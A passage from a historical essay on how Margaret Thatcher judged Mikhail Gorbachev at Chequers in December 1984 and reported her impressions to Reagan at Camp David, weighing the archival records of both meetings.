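The Foreign Office's paper ran to 84 pages, 50 of them on East-West relations, and did not mention Gorbachev. It gave the average age of the Politburo as 67 but did not discuss what would happen when its members died. Thatcher put double question marks in both margins beside the description of the Soviet Union as "a powerful military Empire in decline". She approved of the statement that there was still no sign under Andropov of a willingness to change the fundamentals of the system.

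In the paper, the officials also proposed that Thatcher discuss with Reagan the goal of a "gradual evolution" of the Soviet system towards pluralism. They took those words from George Shultz. Part of the policy she later pressed on Washington therefore came from Washington, and an American who heard it from her could easily have mistaken it for independent British support.

Ministers and officials settled the policy after the academics had gone. Coles recorded on 12 September that Britain would build up contacts with the Soviet Union slowly over the next few years, and that there would be "no public announcement of this change of policy". The ministers and officials thought that the West had little influence on Moscow, and that the government should assume any change in the medium term would not be fundamental. Thatcher would not go to Moscow to see Andropov, but she was prepared to receive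 other senior members of the Politburo, particularly his potential successors.

Howe, Heseltine and Rifkind had all favoured more contact before the seminar. Brown thinks the academics mattered because Thatcher distrusted the Foreign Office and did not get on with Heseltine, whose memorandum on the subject she did not underline at all. The academics had not seen the ministers' papers, so their agreement was independent, and in effect they vouched for advice that Thatcher would not take from the Foreign Office. Brown was one of the eight academics and has some interest in this version of events, but Bullard, who attended on the government side, also thought the seminar's results outstanding.

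### Hungary, a funeral and an invitation

Later in September Thatcher visited Canada, where Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, told her that he had found Gorbachev willing to argue and to make at least verbal concessions. In February 1984 she went to Hungary. Her hosts feared that she would try to detach them from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, and made clear that they would remain loyal to it. She found that conversation went best if she began by accepting that both systems would survive and have to live side by side with fewer weapons. She hoped that the Hungarians would pass this on to Moscow.

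Andropov died soon afterwards, and this time Thatcher went to the funeral. She met his successor, Chernenko, and later said that she had got on very well with him, but her private reaction seems to have been different. Bennett (2021), in *Mikhail Sergeevich Gorbachev*, repeats a story from Tony Bishop, the Foreign Office's principal Russian interpreter, that on the flight home Thatcher told her advisers, "For heaven's sake, try and find me a young Russian!" Bishop told the story to her biographer many years later, so the exact words are uncertain.

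On 4 June Howe recommended inviting three members of the Politburo: Gorbachev, Geidar Aliev and Gromyko. Thatcher agreed the next day, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2014), a list of the papers in the Downing Street file. Gorbachev held no post in the Soviet government that would justify an official visit, so the Foreign Office drafted a letter inviting Gorbachev to lead a parliamentary delegation. It was in the name of Sir Anthony Kershaw, chairman of the House of Commons' foreign affairs committee. The British ambassador delivered the letter on 14 June, with instructions to make clear that Thatcher would receive Gorbachev. At the end of the month she rejected a Foreign Office plan to invite Chernenko as well. Gorbachev accepted in October.

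Andrei Grachev, who later became Gorbachev's spokesman, explains in *Political and Personal* that Gorbachev made the trip to break Gromyko's monopoly on foreign policy and to show the West that a new generation was ready to lead. Braithwaite adds that a successful trip would help Gorbachev in the contest to succeed Chernenko. Gorbachev therefore had good reason to charm his hosts whatever he meant to do with power, so his charm was limited evidence of his intentions.

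Thatcher prepared for the visit by calling in experts again. On the evening of 14 December, five outsiders, four of them academics, briefed her and Howe at Downing Street. She had asked Brown to speak specifically about Gorbachev.

### Lunch at Chequers

Gorbachev arrived for lunch on Sunday 16 December with his wife Raisa, the senior official Leonid Zamyatin, and Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser who later helped design Gorbachev's reforms. Six ministers joined Thatcher at the table.

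According to Thatcher's memoirs, the argument began over the meal, when Gorbachev described Soviet plans to move from big industrial plants to smaller projects and she asked whether free enterprise might make this easier. He indignantly denied that Moscow ran everything from the centre, and told her that if she visited she would see the Soviet people living "joyfully". She asked why, then, they could not leave. Gorbachev replied that 80 per cent of those who wanted to emigrate had done so and that the others had worked on matters of national security. She believed neither statement. She also raised the cases of Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist, and Natan Sharansky, an imprisoned campaigner for Jewish emigration, and Gorbachev referred her to existing Soviet law.

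British coal miners had by then been on strike for nine months, and Thatcher accused the Soviet Union of helping to pay for it. According to Raw Story's *Margaret Thatcher's courting of Mikhail Gorbachev revealed in top secret file* (2014), which quotes the minutes, Gorbachev answered that the Soviet Union "had transferred no funds" to the miners' union, glanced sideways at Zamyatin, and added "as far as I'm aware". The qualification is hard to interpret, because an honest man unsure of his facts would have added it, and so would a dishonest one who realised that the British might have evidence.

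Thatcher's biographer Charles Moore calls her meeting with Gorbachev "extremely abrasive" in The Moscow Times' *When Margaret Thatcher and Mikhail Gorbachev Changed the World*, and says Gorbachev was at one point so angry that he nearly walked out. Moore thinks the meeting succeeded because both discovered they enjoyed the argument.

### The afternoon talks

At three o'clock a smaller group met to discuss arms control. Thatcher kept only Howe, her private secretary Charles Powell and an interpreter. The talks were due to end at half past four, but Gorbachev wanted to continue and stayed until ten to six. According to 10 Downing Street's *Meeting with Mr Gorbachev* (1984), the British record of the afternoon, Thatcher opened as she had in Hungary. She said that neither side could convert the other, and that any change in the communist countries would come only if their own people wanted it.

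Gorbachev showed Thatcher a page from the *New York Times* that compared the three million tonnes of explosives used in the Second World War with the fifteen billion tonnes in the superpowers' nuclear arsenals. Thatcher replied that nuclear weapons had kept the peace, but agreed that both sides could be equally safe with far fewer of them.

Thatcher told Gorbachev that nobody could realistically stop research on SDI, and that the critical stage would come when a country began to turn the results into weapons on a large scale. She said Reagan's hope of using SDI to rid the world of nuclear weapons was "not a viable dream", because defences would encourage the other side to develop new kinds of offensive weapon. Gorbachev said that if SDI was a bargaining position the two sides could find a compromise, but otherwise it would be "another matter". He suggested that the American position was selfish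 towards Western Europe.

In her memoirs Thatcher writes that she saw the danger of letting Gorbachev exploit her differences with Reagan. She says she told him bluntly that he would never divide the allies, and repeated it at the end of the meeting. The British record of the afternoon contains only a milder statement near the beginning, that Britain was a loyal member of the alliance and could speak more frankly to Washington than other governments. She had therefore told Gorbachev that she had access to Reagan and disagreed with him about SDI. Any Soviet leader who wanted to stop SDI, even one who was lying about everything else, would have had reason to cultivate her.

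Gorbachev himself raised the subject of trust, saying that the most fundamental question for Moscow was whether to trust the Americans. They had failed to ratify SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and he was worried about the influence of Weinberger and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official. Thatcher had told him that Washington wanted better relations. He asked whether she based this on detailed knowledge of American policy or on a general political judgment.

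Thatcher said it was a mixture. Each side wanted to be convinced that the other was sincere, but a "bald assertion of sincerity" could not do that, so each country had to be judged on its record. She said the United States had never used its former monopoly on nuclear weapons to threaten anyone, and had failed to ratify SALT II because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. She added that she knew Reagan very well and that the last thing he would ever want was a war.

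Thatcher was vouching for Reagan here, and Gorbachev asked her what any listener should ask someone in that role. Her answer was sensible, but Gorbachev would have done badly by the standard she set. His country's record included Afghanistan, as she had just reminded him, and his own main responsibility for several years had been agriculture, so she had to rely on something other than the record to think well of him.

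Gorbachev was not persuaded about the Americans. He said published documents showed that they had planned to destroy many Soviet cities when they alone had the bomb, and that only the Soviet bomb had stopped them. He and Thatcher drew opposite conclusions from the same years, so the record could not settle the matter either. Thatcher replied that each side would have to make its own judgment, and that more meetings would improve those judgments.

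Howe tried a different approach. He told the Soviet guest that he had heard Reagan say he wanted peace, had later heard Chernenko say the same in Moscow, and felt that both men were speaking from the heart. This was kind, but because Howe described both leaders as sincere, his remark gave a listener almost no help in telling one from the other.

### What she could see and what she could not

Thatcher admits in her memoirs that most of what Gorbachev said was the standard Marxist line, but his manner impressed her. He laughed, followed an argument through and debated sharply. He never read from a prepared brief, using only a small notebook of handwritten jottings. He had read her speeches. "I found myself liking him," she writes, and she decided that his style revealed more about him than his Marxism did.

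Other witnesses agree that Gorbachev's novelty lay in his manner. Grachev writes that Gorbachev brought no concrete proposals because he had no authority to make any. *The Emergence of Gorbachev*, a press report on the visit, observed that he had created excitement "without diverging one whit from standard Kremlin lines". Brown writes in The American that Gorbachev did not go out of his way to defend policies he would later change, though this is easier to notice in hindsight.

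Thatcher could also see that Gorbachev was worried about the Soviet economy. He told her that the country needed to modernise its factories and reform their management, and that it had reached a crucial point in doing so. He thought trade with Britain could grow by 40 or 50 per cent quite quickly. These worries were better evidence of his sincerity than his remarks about peace, because they gave him a reason to want lower military spending. But they were evidence only about the next few years, since a leader who wanted to rebuild the economy and then compete harder with the West, as Gates later feared Gorbachev did, would have had the same worries.

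Thatcher could not tell how much power Gorbachev had or would have. Chernenko was still alive, and the succession was open. Gorbachev told her the Soviet leadership unanimously wanted constructive talks in Geneva. He also told her that the decision to attend had been difficult and that people "in certain circles" had questioned it, which suggests he expected opposition at home.

Thatcher also could not see what Gorbachev intended to do, and he may not have known in much detail himself. Grachev describes his plans for reform at the time as rather vague. Brown thinks Gorbachev did not conclude until 1988 that the system needed a fundamental transformation. If so, even a perfect judge of character in December 1984 would have found a man who wanted to make Soviet communism work better.

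### "We can do business together"

Before Gorbachev left, he and Thatcher agreed to tell the press that the talks had been friendly and constructive, and that they had different outlooks but shared a concern for peace and for reducing arms on the basis of balance. They would also say that they both wanted the mutual trust that progress on arms control required. Thatcher told her officials to give Britain's European partners only a very limited briefing.

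The next day, just before Thatcher left for China to sign the agreement on Hong Kong, the BBC's John Cole asked her whether the meeting had made her more or less optimistic about détente and world peace. According to the transcript, *TV Interview for BBC*, she replied, "I am cautiously optimistic. I like Mr. Gorbachev. We can do business together." She immediately added that they each firmly believed in their own political system and that "We are never going to change one another." But she said they both wanted to prevent war, and both thought the disarmament talks were more likely to succeed if the two sides built up confidence in each other. For that reason, they favoured cooperation on trade and culture, and more contacts between politicians.

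So the "business" was arms control and the exchanges that would support it. People can do business with someone whose aims they dislike if each side has something the other wants and neither expects to be cheated. Thatcher did not predict that Gorbachev would reform the Soviet Union, even when Cole asked whether he had struck her as flexible and, in Soviet terms, liberal. She answered only that he had been ready to discuss things in detail without sticking to prepared statements.

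Thatcher then said that she had also had a genuine discussion with Chernenko and got on very well with him. Six months earlier she had refused to invite him to Britain. If her public praise covered both men, an outsider had little reason to treat it as a judgment on Gorbachev in particular. Most of the rest of her answer repeated the lines she had agreed with Gorbachev the day before. Only "I like Mr. Gorbachev" and the remark about business went beyond them, and she knew that both Gorbachev and Reagan would hear those words.

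*Margaret Thatcher's Views on Mikhail Gorbachev*, on the teaching website World History Commons, interprets the interview as a subtle rebuke to Reagan and an attempt to influence the choice of the next Soviet leader. Little in the transcript supports this. Thatcher did not criticise Reagan's language, and when Cole asked about a summit between Reagan and Chernenko, she advised against hurrying. She also praised Chernenko, which she had no need to do if she was trying to promote Gorbachev over him. The interview may still have helped Gorbachev in Moscow, but that would not show that she intended it to.

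The government's statement to Parliament on 20 December was more cautious still. Rifkind called the talks "business-like and friendly", according to Hansard (1984), the official report of proceedings. He said Thatcher had stressed to Gorbachev that the West sincerely wanted security with fewer weapons. He added that any agreement would need adequate verification. He gave no opinion on whether Gorbachev was sincere.

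### What the interpreter saw

Bishop interpreted for Gorbachev's hosts at several meetings during the visit and wrote a personal assessment of Gorbachev for the Cabinet Office. Brown reports that he delivered it on 3 January 1985, twelve days after Thatcher had given Reagan her own opinion at Camp David, so it could not have informed what she told him.

Much of Bishop's assessment supports her. He noticed Gorbachev's energy and "air of competence and confidence", and admired his ability to defuse a tense moment with a joke. After parrying one of Thatcher's attacks, Gorbachev winked at Bishop over his shoulder. Bishop also thought Gorbachev's belief in the "rightness and superiority of the Soviet system" was heartfelt, which matches what Thatcher told the BBC. The word "sincere" is ambiguous here, because a sincere believer in Soviet communism was not obviously a safer neighbour for Western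 Europe.

But Thatcher's audience did not hear that Bishop had twice seen Gorbachev lose his composure during the visit, when his hosts raised the fate of dissidents. At a lunch with the Labour opposition, its leader, Neil Kinnock, provoked what Bishop called "an intemperate outburst of obscenities and threats" about Sharansky, who was in prison and would stay there. Gorbachev said afterwards that his candour showed how comradely the meeting had been. He left Bishop with a "chill impression" of a man "conscious of power" and ready to use it ruthlessly if he had to.

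Bishop's evidence is valuable because he watched Gorbachev with people whom Gorbachev had less reason to impress than the prime minister. He saw a temper that someone relying on Gorbachev's charm might have overlooked, and an outburst is harder to plan than a joke. But the outburst turned out to be a poor guide to what Gorbachev would do about Sharansky, whom his government released in February 1986.

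### Was she looking for someone like him?

In her memoirs, Thatcher rejects critics' later claim that Gorbachev had dazzled her: "I spotted him because I was searching for someone like him." She says she had always believed that the right individual could one day challenge the Soviet system from inside, and that the West should find and cultivate the most likely person in the rising generation.

Brown's research supports only part of this. He obtained Thatcher's marked copy of his seminar paper and found that she had underlined many passages but none of his points in Gorbachev's favour. He concludes that she was not yet looking for such a person when she read it. She first suggested inviting Gorbachev during the discussion at Chequers, after Brown had said more about him. Later evidence fits the claim much better. She asked for information about both Gorbachev and Grigory Romanov, the other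 main contender, and after Andropov's funeral she wanted to meet a young Russian. Braithwaite also thinks that the passage, though written with hindsight, probably reflects her thinking at the time.

Others brought Gorbachev to Thatcher's attention, so saying she "spotted" him still gives her too much credit. Brown named Gorbachev to her, Trudeau recommended him, and Howe put him on a list with two other men. Braithwaite recalls that British officials in London and Moscow had pressed for the invitation. Thatcher writes that in the autumn of 1983 she did not foresee how important Gorbachev would be.

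Her claim is also a strange defence against the charge of being dazzled, because a person searching for a reformer is more likely to think she has found one. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence that fits what one already believes or hopes. Thatcher writes that when she first heard of Gorbachev's reputation for open-mindedness, she reflected that it "might be just a matter of style". Fifteen months later his style convinced her, and she gave less weight to his words, which pointed the other way.

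This kind of bias makes an endorsement weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the hawk's endorsement raised the probability of sincerity from 0.20 to 0.67. If Thatcher's hope of finding a reformer led her to endorse 30 per cent of insincere rivals instead of 10, her endorsement would raise it only to 0.40. Because of her long record of hostility to communism, a listener who did not know about her search for a reformer would still take her for a hawk and trust her too much.

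Some evidence suggests that the bias was not severe. Thatcher mostly sided with the historians who believed that one person could do almost nothing to change a totalitarian system, so she did not start out expecting Gorbachev to succeed. Braithwaite writes that after Chequers she was still unsure whether he represented the old Soviet ambitions in a more attractive and therefore more dangerous form, and that her visit to Moscow in 1987 largely removed the doubt. By December 1984 she had decided only that Gorbachev could listen, argue and negotiate, and an afternoon of argument is a reasonable way to find that out.

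## What Thatcher told Reagan at Camp David

Before she saw Reagan, Thatcher gave her opinion of Gorbachev to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. She had flown to Beijing to sign the Hong Kong agreement and met Deng on the afternoon of 19 December, three days after the lunch at Chequers. According to the British minutes, HKinTexts' *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and Chairman Deng Xiaoping* (1984), they turned to the coming arms negotiations after discussing Hong Kong. Deng asked her to persuade Reagan not to develop weapons in space, although he understood that the Americans hoped to force Soviet concessions on missiles. He then asked what she thought of Gorbachev.

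Thatcher told Deng that she had enjoyed meeting Gorbachev and "felt that she could do business with him". She said Moscow kept calling the Americans insincere about disarmament, but she thought Reagan hoped to be remembered for cutting arms in his second term. When Deng asked whether she had asked Gorbachev if the Soviet Union sincerely wanted to disarm, she said she had drawn her own conclusions but did not say what they were, according to HKinTexts. She said the Russians had no right to call the West insincere while their troops occupied Afghanistan, but that it was in their economic interest to spend less on arms.

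Deng used a stricter test than Thatcher, who was relying on her estimate of where Soviet interests lay. He was waiting for a substantial concession as evidence of Soviet sincerity. China wanted Moscow to remove "three obstacles" to better relations, which were Afghanistan, Cambodia and the Soviet troops on China's border. Removing any of them would have been a substantial concession, and so far Moscow had refused to remove even one.

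### Half an hour at Aspen Lodge

The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Saturday 22 December 1984* (1984), taken from Thatcher's appointment diary, records that she called on Vice President Bush at nine in the morning and landed at Camp David at half past ten. She and Reagan talked in Aspen Lodge for about half an hour with only two notetakers present, her private secretary Charles Powell and Peter Sommer of the National Security Council (NSC) staff. Bush, Shultz, McFarlane and a few others then joined them for a wider meeting and lunch, and she left at half past one.

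The State Department's talking points for Reagan's meeting with Thatcher include the line "I would like to hear of your meeting with Gorbachev". But the two leaders had much else to discuss. Before Thatcher arrived, Richard Burt, the State Department's senior official for Europe, told Shultz that civil aviation was "the source of our most bitter differences", and Thatcher argued about airline lawsuits both before and during lunch.

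There are two official records of the talks, both summaries rather than transcripts. The British one, the National Security Archive's *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984), is dated the day of the meeting, and the American one is dated 28 December, six days later. Powell also handed Sommer a two-page paper, written in Thatcher's voice, with her impressions of Gorbachev.

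| What Thatcher said | American record | British record | Two-page paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev was open and charming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The more charming the adversary, the more dangerous | Yes | No | No |
| Basic Soviet policy had not changed | Yes | No | No, but he was "completely loyal to the Soviet system" |
| One could do business with him | No | No | Yes |
| He favoured some economic reform | Yes | Yes | No |
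| Moscow would bring serious proposals to Geneva, or so he claimed | Yes | No | Yes |
| She had told him that the United States was sincere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deploying SDI would cause serious difficulties | Yes, in the wider meeting | Yes, in both meetings | No |

The two records describe Gorbachev's manner in nearly the same words. Both also report his claim that 89 per cent of those who applied to emigrate had received permission, although Thatcher's memoirs give the figure as 80. She told Reagan that she did not believe the claim. According to the American record, she said she could not check the number, but it clearly conflicted with what British Jewish groups had told her.

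The American and British records differ over the striking miners. In the American record, Gorbachev answers Thatcher's question about Soviet money for the strikers with "this has nothing to do with us". In the British one, he says something similar about communists in British trade unions. Neither includes the "as far as I'm aware" or the sideways glance that appear in the Chequers minutes, so Reagan seems not to have heard about one of the more revealing moments of the lunch.

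Thatcher's two most guarded remarks appear only in the American record. After praising Gorbachev and his wife, she said that she often told herself "the more charming the adversary, the more dangerous". Later, with Bush, Shultz and McFarlane listening, she said that basic Soviet policy had clearly not changed, although Gorbachev was willing and able to debate it. An American notetaker had no obvious reason to invent either remark, and the second fits her own paper's description of Gorbachev's loyalty to the Soviet system.

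Thatcher's remark that dangerous adversaries are more charming weakens her other evidence, because she was relying mostly on Gorbachev's manner. If the remark was true, his charm should have made Reagan slightly more suspicious. She probably meant only that she had stayed wary. Even so, Reagan would have learned from her full report that the likely next Soviet leader was more pleasant than those in power and could sustain an argument, but not that Soviet aims were any different.

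### Did she say "do business"?

Neither record of the Camp David meeting has Thatcher telling Reagan that the West could "do business" with Gorbachev. She had used the phrase on the BBC on 17 December and to Deng two days later, and the popular version of the story seems to have moved it to Camp David. RealClearPublicAffairs (2020), marking the anniversary of the meeting, has her saying it there.

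She may still have said it to Reagan. According to Hansard, Thatcher told Parliament afterwards that she had given the president an account of her visit to China, yet neither record of the Camp David talks mentions China, so the notetakers plainly missed things or left them out. She could also have said it during the ride in the golf cart or the walk between the lodges. But neither of the two people who wrote down her description of Gorbachev recorded her most famous phrase about him.

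Thatcher had already given her opinion of Gorbachev on television, so Reagan did not need the Camp David meeting to learn it. Shultz writes in his memoirs that her enthusiasm "had been clear from her public statements" before she arrived. The meeting matters more for what she added in private. Her public phrase was warm and short, but at Camp David she surrounded her praise with warnings. We would expect this if she was speaking to two audiences, since Gorbachev could hear the BBC but not her conversation with Reagan.

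Reagan later remembered Thatcher as more hopeful about Gorbachev than the records show. In 1990 he told journalists that she had said Gorbachev was different from the other Kremlin leaders and had believed "there was a chance for a great opening", according to *Gorby versus Thatcher* (Murray, 2014). Both records support the first claim, but neither contains anything like the second. By 1990 Reagan had met Gorbachev many times and the Berlin Wall had come down, so he may have been remembering what she told him later.

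### The paper that went to McFarlane

The phrase did reach the White House in writing that day. "I certainly found him a man one could do business with", the two-page paper says. It also says "I actually rather liked him" and, in the same sentence, describes him as completely loyal to the Soviet system but prepared to listen and "make up his own mind".

Powell gave the paper to the American notetaker, although it addresses Reagan as "you" and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation catalogues the British copy as a message to him. On 24 December, *Memorandum From Peter Sommer of the National Security Council Staff* forwarded the paper to McFarlane and recommended that he review it. The memorandum explained that the paper was more specific and detailed than what Thatcher had told the president, and that Powell had asked Sommer not to circulate it widely within the American government. McFarlane marked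 neither "Approve" nor "Disapprove" on the form. Copies went to Matlock and to his NSC colleague Ronald Lehman, whose files on the Geneva talks supplied the text that the State Department has since published.

McFarlane may have read the paper and not bothered with the form. He may also have taken it to Reagan. But the memorandum does not show that either man saw it, so Murray's claim that Thatcher "told Reagan" these things in the note goes beyond the evidence. Its readers were most probably Sommer, Matlock and Lehman.

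For years historians could not read it either. American archivists released the covering memorandum, Sommer's *The President's Meeting with Mrs. Thatcher* (1984), in 2000 but kept the paper secret. The British copy became public only in 2014. Until then, the American files open to historians showed that the conversation had taken place but did not contain the phrase "do business".

Powell's request helped guard against a leak, which would have embarrassed Thatcher with Gorbachev and might have ended their contact. It also meant that the doubters at the Pentagon were unlikely to see the fullest version of her case. Thatcher's office could be just as secretive with British officials. After she asked at Camp David for an American briefing on SDI in London, her office hid the arrangement from the Foreign Office for more than a week, according to Civil Service World's *Thatcher kept FCO officials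 in the dark over Reagan security briefing* (2016).

In his covering note, Sommer picked out two "interesting points" from the paper. Gorbachev had made much of how difficult it had been for Moscow to decide to return to Geneva, and he had claimed that the Russians would come with serious new proposals. Sommer did not mention that Thatcher liked Gorbachev or thought one could do business with him. He was preparing for talks two weeks away and naturally wanted to know what the other side would bring. Still, both points were Gorbachev's own statements, which he could have made whether or not he was sincere.

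The paper's best evidence is Thatcher's statement that her overriding impression was of Russians "genuinely fearful of the immense cost" of keeping up with another American advance in technology. She thought they were therefore prepared to negotiate seriously if they believed that Reagan was politically committed to reductions. This gave Reagan a reason to expect serious bargaining regardless of Gorbachev's character, though the outcome would depend partly on whether Moscow believed Reagan.

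### Vouching for Reagan to Gorbachev

According to the British record, Thatcher told Reagan that her "main task" had been to convince Gorbachev that the Americans were sincere about reducing arms. The American record does not rank her aims, but it includes more of what she said. She had told Gorbachev that Reagan was an honourable man who sincerely wanted better relations. When Gorbachev brought up the old American plans for nuclear attack, she answered that of course the Americans had aimed weapons at his country, since Moscow was preaching world communism.

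She had also told Gorbachev about a letter that Reagan wrote by hand to Brezhnev soon after becoming president. Reagan had put his heart and soul into it, she said, and after months of silence had received a formal typed reply. Gorbachev did not seem to know about the letter and did not react. If he really did not know of it, Brezhnev's circle had kept evidence of Reagan's intentions from a man already near the top of the party.

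Thatcher vouched for Reagan more strongly than for Gorbachev. In all three documents, she told Gorbachev that Reagan was sincere, using that word or something close to it. She told Reagan that Gorbachev was open, able, worried about his economy and ready to talk, but in none of the documents did she call him sincere about disarmament. The difference was reasonable, since she had known Reagan since before either of them took office and Gorbachev for only an afternoon. Later accounts tend to obscure it by describing her as Gorbachev's sponsor in Washington and leaving out that she had spent much of Sunday afternoon at Chequers vouching for Reagan.

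Neither record shows Reagan asking Deng's question, whether Gorbachev meant what he said. When Thatcher reported that Moscow would bring serious proposals to Geneva, Reagan replied, "we hope so", and returned to his fear that the Soviets wanted the talks mainly for propaganda.

### Why Reagan listened to her

Reagan already trusted Thatcher when she arrived. Shultz writes that the president "had immense confidence in her", and Brown calls her the foreign leader to whom Reagan felt closest. They did not always agree. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1984* describes a quarrel over the American invasion of Grenada, which was still fresh at the start of 1984, and her irritation that February at American policy in Lebanon, which she thought incoherent. The two kept such disputes private where they could. Reagan therefore had some reason to think that she would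 tell him privately when she thought he was wrong.

At Camp David she added to this credit by describing how she had dealt with Gorbachev. She had told him that trying to divide Britain from the United States was pointless, and she repeated this to Bush over breakfast, to Reagan in private, then to the wider meeting, and finally to the press, to whom she said, "Wedge-driving is just not on!" She also reported that she had defended American research on SDI and denied that it had anything to do with a first strike.

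Reagan was most struck that Thatcher had made much the same case to Gorbachev as he had made to Gromyko in September, "without exchanging a word in advance", as he put it. He had talked to Gromyko about communism's ambition to dominate the world, American restraint after 1945 and the harm that Soviet emigration policy did to relations. He told Thatcher he was amazed. Reagan (1984), in his *Diary Entry* for the day, called it "an amazing coincidence" and noted that she had ruled out any split between their countries, but wrote nothing about what sort of man Gorbachev was.

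The coincidence was less amazing than Reagan thought, because these were standard Western arguments and he and Thatcher had shared an outlook for years. It gave him good reason to believe that she wanted what he wanted, but no direct evidence about Gorbachev.

Thatcher's account gave Reagan a rough comparison of how two Soviet leaders had responded to similar Western arguments within three months, though neither record shows him noticing it. When Reagan quoted Lenin and Stalin on world domination, Gromyko changed the subject. Gorbachev argued back about the American bomb and let Thatcher speak about emigration without interrupting, though he would not debate it. Thatcher herself contrasted him with Gromyko, who she thought would have sharply called emigration an internal matter. The difference was modest, and it was in how the two men argued.

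Thatcher's account of her own conduct was also incomplete. Neither record shows her telling Reagan that she had called his hopes for SDI "not a viable dream" in front of Gorbachev. According to her paper, she left Gorbachev in no doubt that Britain did not share his view of SDI, and that she and Reagan "were at one on this issue". She was candid with Reagan about her doubts during the rest of the morning, but she seems not to have told him that Gorbachev had heard them first, which might have undermined the story about wedges.

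### What she wanted on SDI

Shultz thought that Thatcher's "real purpose" at Camp David was to influence his coming meeting with Gromyko. She supported research on missile defence (SDI) but feared that the United States might deploy a system alone and so separate its security from Western Europe's. Reagan also recorded SDI in his diary as the main topic of the day.

Thatcher first argued that deploying a missile defence would mean renegotiating two treaties, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. If the Soviets thought the Americans were about to acquire a shield, she argued, they would build more missiles to get through it, so a programme meant to reduce nuclear weapons would increase them. A partial shield would be a tempting target for a first strike. It would also have to work automatically, which would make a crisis harder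 to manage. Even a defence that stopped 95 per cent of an attack, she said, would leave more than 60 million people dead.

These practical objections reflected a disagreement about nuclear weapons themselves. Reagan wanted to eliminate them, but Thatcher believed they had given Europe forty years of peace and that abolishing them would make conventional, chemical or biological war more likely.

Shultz answered that a shield did not have to stop every missile. If Soviet planners could not tell how many would get through, they could not tell how much of the American arsenal would survive to retaliate, and this uncertainty would deter them. McFarlane said that Soviet missiles were becoming more mobile and harder to verify, so the existing balance might not last. Reagan added that Moscow could impose only so much austerity on its people, and that keeping up with the United States would test that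 limit.

Thatcher's own evidence supported that last point. She had reported that the Russians feared the cost of competing with SDI, and she took this as a reason to negotiate about it. Reagan could accept her whole report and conclude that SDI was working, so even an accurate account of Gorbachev could leave them as far apart as before on what to do.

Thatcher's own aims give some reason for caution about the report. She wanted the Geneva talks to succeed and SDI to stop at research, and a frightened Soviet leader who was ready to bargain suited both aims. Yet she did not want Reagan to trust Gorbachev too much. Reagan dreamed of abolishing nuclear weapons, and if he fully believed a Soviet leader, he might bargain away the deterrent on which she thought Europe's peace depended. That may be one reason her praise came with so many warnings, although her dislike of communism would explain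 them just as well.

Thatcher also wanted something she could say in public. The two staffs worked out a statement over lunch, Reagan accepted it, and she read it to reporters that afternoon. It had four points:

- The West aimed for balance with the Soviet Union, not superiority.
- Because of the treaties, any deployment related to SDI would have to be a matter for negotiation.
- The overall aim was to strengthen deterrence.
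- East-West negotiations should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

The second point was her main gain. Shultz was also pleased with it, because it distinguished research from deployment and gave him "some running room in Geneva". Since Reagan had agreed to it, Shultz's negotiating instructions would have to reflect it, which got round the argument from Weinberger's Pentagon that the Americans should refuse to discuss SDI at all. This was the visit's clearest effect on American policy, and it concerned missile defence rather than Gorbachev. The gain was limited, because Reagan had promised to negotiate before deploying but not to give up deployment if the negotiations failed. He kept both his research and his hope of using its results.

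### The press conference at Andrews

Thatcher spoke to reporters at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, before flying home. In the transcript, *Press Conference after Camp David talks*, they repeatedly ask whether Reagan had agreed not to deploy SDI. She would not go beyond the four points and told one reporter, "Do not make them fuzzy by putting a gloss on them!"

Thatcher said little about Gorbachev. She described their discussion as realistic, constructive, businesslike and friendly, with "no rose-tinted spectacles on either side". When a reporter asked whether there was now trust between the two superpowers, she replied that both wanted a balance at a lower level of weaponry, since weapons were extremely expensive and both would rather spend the money on their people's standard of living. For that reason she saw "a new opportunity at the moment and a fresh hope". This was the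 closest she came that day to describing the great opening that Reagan later remembered.

Another reporter asked Thatcher whether the West could trust the Russians on arms control. "It is not a question of trust," she said, "it is a question of being able to verify". Good verification would reduce what Reagan stood to lose if Gorbachev cheated, so Reagan would need less trust in him to sign an agreement.

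## Thatcher between Moscow and Washington, 1985 to 1988

Thatcher formed her first opinion of Gorbachev in an afternoon, before he had any power over Soviet foreign policy. By the end of 1988, he had led the Soviet Union for nearly four years, and she had met him three more times.

Thatcher's meeting with Gorbachev at Chernenko's funeral on 13 March 1985 added little. It lasted just under an hour, according to her written answer in Hansard (1985). A newspaper story from the next morning, *On the day Russians buried their leader* (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1985), reports that this was twice as long as diplomats had expected. In the same story, Thatcher emphasises that she and Reagan both want nuclear weapons to be phased out eventually. Reagan hoped for this but Thatcher did not, so either the reporter misunderstood her or she was making Reagan's case for him in Moscow.

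In *Radio Interview for BBC (visiting Moscow)* that evening, Thatcher said that she could still do business with Gorbachev and still liked him. She called him "the foremost exponent of communism" and rejected the interviewer's suggestion of a "special relationship", saying she got on with many people she disagreed with. She and Gorbachev had talked mostly about SDI, and she had given him the position on research and deployment that she and Reagan had settled at Camp David in December. That would have disappointed Gorbachev if he had hoped to use her doubts about SDI against Reagan.

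Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser the next year, wrote that "Madam" had been "all compliments and charm" at the meeting (quoted in Grachev). He suspected that Thatcher was counting on Gorbachev to get the better of Kohl, Mitterrand and even Reagan. Bush and Shultz, whom she also saw in Moscow, had their own meeting with Gorbachev, so Washington now had some first-hand evidence too.

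### Geneva and Reykjavik

Thatcher did not see Gorbachev again for two years. Anything she told Reagan about him before the Geneva summit of November 1985 rested on about six hours of conversation, five of them before he took office. She and Reagan had many chances to discuss him. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Reagan Library*, they exchanged hundreds of letters and messages while in office, and each was the other's most prolific correspondent among heads of government.

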